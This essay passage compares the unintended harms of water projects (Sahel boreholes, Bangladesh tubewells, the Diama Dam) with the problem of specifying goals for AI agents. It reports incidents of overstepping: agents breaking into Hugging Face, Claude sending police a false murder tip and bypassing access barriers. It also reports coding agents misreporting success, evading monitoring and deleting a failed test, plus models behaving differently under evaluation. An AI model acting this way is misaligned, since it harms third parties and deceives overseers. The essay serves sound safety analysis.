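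Suppose an agent is deciding whether to drill a borehole. It estimates an 80% chance that the local herders want one, in which case the borehole would be worth 10. It also estimates a 20% chance that they are saving the grass for a bad year, in which case the borehole would be harmful, with a value of −20.

- If the agent drills without asking, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- If it asks first and drills only if they agree, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8, minus the cost of asking.

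Asking is worthwhile if it costs less than 4. An agent certain that the herders wanted the borehole would see no value in asking.

This method could have prevented the trouble at the Christine borehole, where officials thought the pasture was unused but the neighbouring herders knew it was in use. It would have failed in Bangladesh in 1970, because families wanted pumps, would have told the agent so, and knew no more about the arsenic than the agent did.

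The main objection is that people can only approve of what they can see. In a hypothetical example from Dragan, a user asks an AI for a table at a full restaurant. The AI hacks the booking system and replaces somebody else's reservation. The user sees only the new booking and gives the AI a good rating. Dragan also mentions an experiment in which training on human ratings made an AI's work look better to the raters while the work itself got worse.

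Dragan replies that newer models can often identify what people would want. If you ask one about the house of cards, the answer will be to leave it alone. The difficulty is making this knowledge part of what training rewards. Asking the model directly seemed promising to her, but in 2024 a model's answer to a moral question could still change from no to yes when the user stopped asking for an explanation. She also thinks training should encourage agents to request oversight before they make important decisions.

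An incident in July 2026 suggests that knowing what people want is still not enough. Agents made by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Großmann quotes one agent that recognised, without having to ask anyone, that the attack was outside the intended scope, but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

### Penalties for side effects

A designer can subtract points for changes that the goal doesn't mention. The agent then maximises

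*G* − λ × Σ *w*ᵢ|*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|,

where *G* is its success at the stated goal, *x*ᵢ is the level of some other variable, such as the amount of pasture, and *b*ᵢ is the baseline for that variable. The weight *w*ᵢ reflects how much the variable matters, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty.

The size of an agent's penalty depends on the baseline. Suppose a district's pasture falls from 100 to 40 in a dry year, and would have fallen to 70 without the borehole. If the baseline is the pasture at the start, the agent is penalized for a loss of 60, half of which was due to the weather. If the baseline is what would have happened without the borehole, it is penalized for 30. The second baseline is fairer, but someone has to estimate the 70. In the Ferlo, the plots that researchers fenced off from livestock gave them a baseline of this kind for grazing.

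A penalty could have helped at Diama, where planners already had warnings about bilharzia and could have put infections on the list of variables.

Comparing the groundwater with even a perfect baseline would probably have missed the arsenic, because it was already in the aquifer. The wells changed only how much of it people drank. Somebody would have had to list arsenic intake as a variable, which requires already suspecting arsenic.

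A list of forbidden actions can have similar gaps. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions that the company did not intend its Claude models to take. In a July test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model sent a tip claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

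Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model was told not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The task was to do something typical of each page, and sending a tip is the typical use of a tip form. Nothing in the task accounted for the detectives' time or the victim's family.

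Anthropic could add forms to the list, but then the agent couldn't book an appointment or ask a shop a question. The existing ban on destructive submissions might have been enough if the model had counted a false murder tip as destructive, so the incident involved a failure of judgement as well as a gap in the list.

In other incidents in Anthropic's report, Claude got around restrictions that did exist. It bypassed barriers to data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its web-fetching tool. A longer list of restrictions would not have prevented these incidents. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of all these cases as minimal. They show how an agent can fail when restrictions are incomplete or get in its way, but not how often it does.

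One difficulty with penalties is that useful projects often have large effects. The purpose of the Diama Dam was to change the river, so a strong penalty would have blocked it, and a weak one might have protected nobody. A partial answer is to use the penalty as an alarm, so that an agent must get approval before doing anything it expects to cause a large change in anything.

An agent can also learn what people care about from how they have left a place. Dragan mentions a colleague's work on inferring that somebody cares about a house of cards from the fact that it exists. Thick grass within reach of hungry herds might likewise be a sign that someone is saving it.

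### Keeping objectives separate

Reservoir planners often keep their objectives separate instead of adding them into a single score. They look for plans that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another, and let people choose among them. *Rival framings* (Quinn, Reed and colleagues, 2017) tested this approach on the four largest reservoirs of Vietnam's Red River basin. Keeping these reservoirs full generates more electricity but leaves less room to hold back a flood before it reaches Hanoi, where the dikes are 13.4 metres high.

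The researchers wrote the objectives in four ways and had a computer search for good operating policies under each. One version, meant to be especially cautious, calculated the average flood damage in each of 50 simulated 20-year periods and minimised the highest average. Damage rose very steeply once the water passed 11.25 metres.

Several of the resulting policies kept the reservoirs full and did well on electricity, but would not have protected Hanoi from a once-in-a-hundred-years flood. The problem was that flood damage was averaged over the years. Damage of 20 in one year and none in the other 19 has the same average as damage of 1 every year, so the average doesn't distinguish a disaster from minor yearly flooding.

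Another version minimised the water level that the yearly peak exceeded in only 1% of years. Its policies did protect the city from the hundred-year flood, with the same reservoirs and river model.

In the earlier Sahel example, a borehole raised a district's herd from 1,000 to 3,000 cattle in wet years but could lead to the loss of nearly all of them in a dry one. If one year in ten is dry and the herd regrows at once, the herd averages about 2,700 with the borehole and 1,000 without it. Real herds take years to regrow, so this average overstates the borehole's benefit. In the worst year, the herd is roughly zero with the borehole and 1,000 without it. An official who saw both the average and the worst-year figures would at least have had to think about the dry year.

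Separate columns would probably not have revealed the extra births in Arsi. The planners wanted to save women labour and might have added columns for infant deaths or children's weight, but few people planning taps would think to add one for births.

Keeping objectives separate also leaves open which plan to choose. The Red River policy that did most to prevent extreme floods let the water pass the first alarm level of 6 metres more often, which keeps the dikes under pressure for longer. No formula can settle how much of one danger people should accept to reduce the other, but combining both into a single score would have fixed an answer without showing people that there was a choice.

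Consulting people about their aims doesn't remove the need to check the formula. Hanoi's residents could easily have approved of "minimise expected flood damage" without realising that it favoured hydropower. Quinn and colleagues recommend scoring the policies from each version of the formula on the measures used in all the others, which is how they found the problem. This takes a lot of computation, about 2.1 million computing hours in total for their four versions.

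The results also depend on the model of the river. In the main tests, the river's future flow varied in the same way as its past flow. In a follow-up, *Exploring how changing monsoonal dynamics and human pressures challenge multireservoir management*, Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2018) found that a stronger and more variable monsoon worsens the conflicts between objectives.

The same issue arises in training AI models, which have to be helpful, honest and harmless at once. Großmann cites a 2026 finding that improving one kind of alignment can worsen another, and a 2025 argument that developers can manage conflicting objectives together without resolving the conflict. The Red River work supports the second view, as long as people keep making the choices.

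### What AI systems for water aim at

The Red River search used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies policies and selects among them, to set 176 numbers controlling the reservoirs. Its objectives covered electricity, floods and the shortfall in water for farms and other users. The search squared the shortfall, so a 20% shortage counted four times as much as a 10% shortage. This protects farmers from severe shortages, but none of the objectives covered disease. A similar search on the Senegal River could have found an excellent irrigation policy without accounting for the snails that spread disease.

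Reservoir operators rarely follow optimised policies like these. Many use more informal procedures, partly because they doubt that the simulations are realistic enough.

*A Responsible Artificial Intelligence Framework for Groundwater Modeling* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI is also less common in groundwater management than in healthcare, energy or finance. The researchers trained two kinds of neural network to forecast groundwater levels in the middle of the Heihe basin, in north-western China. The systems give advice but don't act on it. Their goal is a small prediction error, which the researchers measure in several ways, including the average difference between the forecast and true levels.

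A low average error is a reasonable goal for a forecast, but it can hide the errors that matter most. If a forecast is wrong by 10 centimetres in nine villages and by 2 metres in the tenth, the average error is only 29 centimetres, even though the tenth village's pumps may run dry. The average also gives overestimates and underestimates equal weight, although overestimating the water is usually more dangerous.

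Besides accuracy, Chen and colleagues check how well the networks perform under uncertainty and which inputs affect their forecasts most. Water and farming officials would still decide how much water to pump. If they used a perfect forecast to find out how much they could pump before the wells failed, a better AI system could lead to a lower water table.

### Pilots, monitoring and stopping rules

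Planners can start with a few villages, measure effects outside the project's goal, and agree in advance on a result that would make them stop. At Richard-Toll, most stool tests were positive for intestinal schistosomiasis by late 1989, but the regional control programme began only in 1994. A rule requiring treatment and canal clearing once 10% of tests were positive would have started the response about five years earlier. The rule could not have undone the dam, and a dam cannot be piloted at a small scale.

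A five-year pilot of tubewells would have ended before the first skin lesions appeared, and a pilot of the Sahel's boreholes in the wet years before 1968 would also have looked like a success. If the tubewells were saving children, a longer pilot would have meant more children dying while planners waited for the results. Testing the water is better than waiting for illness, since a laboratory can find arsenic in a new well on its first day, but planners have to know what to test for.

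Pilots also miss rare harms. If none of *n* people in a trial falls ill, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. A trial in which all 3,000 participants stay healthy can't rule out a risk of one in 1,000, which would mean 50,000 cases in a population of 50 million.

The same arithmetic applies to AI agents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of them and evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests. If a behavior occurs in 2% of sessions, a trial of 50 sessions has a 36% chance of containing no cases of it, while a trial of 200 has less than a 2% chance.

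Many agents intended for public benefit never reach a pilot. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles, 2026) reviewed 112 papers on such agents and found that only 28 reported any real-world use or small test. The rest were conceptual or used only simulations. The review relied on titles and abstracts, so it may have missed some tests.

A more basic objection is that an agent may behave differently in a test than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results a lot, for better if the description was right and for worse if it was wrong.

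These agents may therefore be somewhat safer in use than their scores suggest. But Großmann cites another 2026 study in which models trained on texts about safety testing refused more harmful requests on safety tests, which could make them look safer than they are. Developers can compare how models behave in tests and in real use, and Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has started to track the difference.

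A test score can become a proxy the way "improved" water sources did. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests that somebody built.

Monitoring real use has limits too. Großmann cites a proof that no general method can always tell whether an action will cause harm while a sufficiently complex system is running. But the proof is about methods meant to cover every possible system and harm. A monitor for one kind of harm can still be useful, just as a test for arsenic is useful although it can't detect every poison.

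The false murder tip shows how late detection can be. The model sent it on 18 July, and police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic then switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

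AI companies have also halted training after incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of the company's reinforcement learning had resumed by September, while some high-risk training environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring. OpenAI committed to a two-week pause of its own reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face attack. At Christine, stopping the pump was easy only until the next drought. Similarly, these pauses show that a company can stop training briefly, but not that it would stop for long if its competitors carried on.

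### A right to refuse

A planner who adds up gains and losses will approve a project that benefits farmers by 100 and harms herders by 30. If the herders can refuse, it goes ahead only if they get something worth at least 30 in return. A right to refuse can thus make the planner compensate people for a side effect.

A right to refuse would have helped the herders in Niger who petitioned against the government's pumps, because they understood the danger and lacked only the power to act on it. It would not have caught the arsenic in Bangladesh, where families were free to refuse tubewells but bought millions of them. At Diama, the right would have been useful only if someone had first told the villagers about the warnings of bilharzia.

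Giving one group a veto can also harm people in greater need. Local herders wanted to keep Malian herds away from Christine, but in 1973 those herds were fleeing a drought. A more limited right could reduce this problem, such as letting residents halt a project for a fixed time during an independent review, or letting them set conditions, as many herders at Christine wanted to do.

People affected by AI agents rarely have even this. The Philadelphia police did not know that a test was using their website. Website owners can refuse access by requiring a fee or a token, but this gives them little protection if an agent works around the barrier, as some of the Claude models did.

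Chen and colleagues' plan for responsible groundwater forecasting gives communities duties, including looking after daily water safety, protecting nature and joining public discussions, but no power to stop a decision. Many designers have not yet decided who the community is. Nemkova and colleagues found that 73% of the papers in their review named no place where the agent would work. Papers on health or the environment named one 37% to 40% of the time, but papers on institutions and social policy did so only 13% of the time, even though laws and politics vary so much between places.

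### How far the comparison holds

An AI agent could have an important advantage over the old aid agencies because it can read far more than any official. An agent planning wells in Bangladesh in 1984 could have found the previous year's report of arsenic poisoning across the border in West Bengal. It could also have read about bilharzia in Sudan's canals before anyone built the Diama Dam. But in 1970 there was no arsenic report, and much of what herders know about their pastures has never been written down.

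Speed could make an agent more dangerous. People in Bangladesh sank their wells over decades, so a warning in the 1980s could still have changed the location and depth of many of them. If a programme builds wells at a steady pace for 30 years and the first people fall ill after ten, two-thirds of the wells are still unbuilt by then. Every well would be in use long before anyone fell ill if agents organised the same programme in one year.

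Some automated systems already act too quickly for people to intervene. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, gives the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs from many companies reacted to each other and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. People reversed the damage afterwards, which is often impossible when the harm is cancer or the death of a herd.

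Copies of one model tend to make the same mistake, and Pérez-Ortiz warns that wide reliance on the same models can let a local failure spread. If an agent makes a harmful error once in 10,000 tasks and its copies do a million tasks a day, they will make 100 such errors a day. A developer can correct all the copies at once, whereas Bangladesh had to test its wells one by one, but the correction would not repair what the copies had already built.

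Aid agencies have many staff, work with limited budgets and answer to politicians. All three slow a project down and give people a chance to object, as Barral did before the second season at Christine. They also let everyone blame someone else, as happened after the arsenic poisoning. Critch and Russell put harms that nobody is clearly responsible for in a separate category, and agents from several companies working together could easily cause such harms.

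Critch and Russell also compare algorithms with food. Small amounts of lead can slowly damage people's mental health, but diners can't notice it in a single meal, so regulators require tests. This is similar to the arsenic case, and it suggests that for slow, invisible harms, a universal testing rule may work better than a more careful goal for each agent.

The Claude incidents are weak evidence about harms of that kind, because they involved websites and were discovered within months. AI agents have not been widely used for long enough to reveal a harm that takes ten years to appear.

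### Can a goal ever be complete?

Some people think researchers can permanently solve alignment, the task of making AI systems act as people intend. Großmann finds this view in a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants AI development to stop until someone solves alignment. Others think no goal for a complex society can ever be complete.

Pérez-Ortiz belongs to the second group and borrows a distinction from planning theory between "tame" and "wicked" problems. Turning a wind farm's turbines to get the most energy is tame, because everyone agrees on the aim and can measure success. In a wicked problem, such as poverty or the loss of wildlife, people dispute the aim, each action changes the system, and nobody can safely learn by trial and error or be sure of having succeeded. For the hardest wicked problems, Pérez-Ortiz recommends building AI systems that people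 can keep monitoring and revising.

The paper also makes the testable claim that AI systems optimised without regard for wider consequences are more likely to destabilise society and nature than to stabilise them. The water cases don't fully support the equivalent claim about aid, because Bangladesh's wells probably did more good than harm even though they were built with little regard for wider consequences.

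Großmann lists three obstacles to a complete goal. People have to agree on what they value, find out what they want and what an action will do, and update the goal as their values change. An AI system may change those values, as the taps in Arsi may have done when parents began to invest more in their children's education.

He also argues that a bad outcome does not prove an agent had the wrong goal. As in negligence law, we should judge the agent by intentions fixed beforehand and by what was knowable at the time. By that standard, an agent that drilled the first tubewells in 1970 would have been well aligned, even though its wells would have poisoned people.

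In 2025, Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling offered a more modest version of the hopeful view. They accept that people's values differ and propose that AI follow principles chosen by a fair process. Großmann replies that this only moves the difficulty to defining a fair process. That is true, but moving it may still be progress. At Christine, most of those who wanted the pump could agree on when it should run, even though the herders could not agree on what the grass was worth compared with the water.

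The Red River study supports both sides. A better formula protected Hanoi much better from floods, so careful specification clearly helps. But the researchers could not tell beforehand which formula was faulty. They found out by judging the policies on measures the formula had left out, and they had those measures because people already understood floods.

Most of the water projects did not need a complete goal. One extra line about infections at Diama, or about dry-year pasture in the Sahel, could have prevented much of the harm. But nobody can write every such line in advance, so much depends on how an agent behaves in situations its instructions don't cover. A sensible temporary worker with Claude's list of restrictions would not have sent the police a false tip. If developers can train agents to show the same judgement, short, incomplete instructions may be good enough for many tasks,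 though someone would still need to check for harm.
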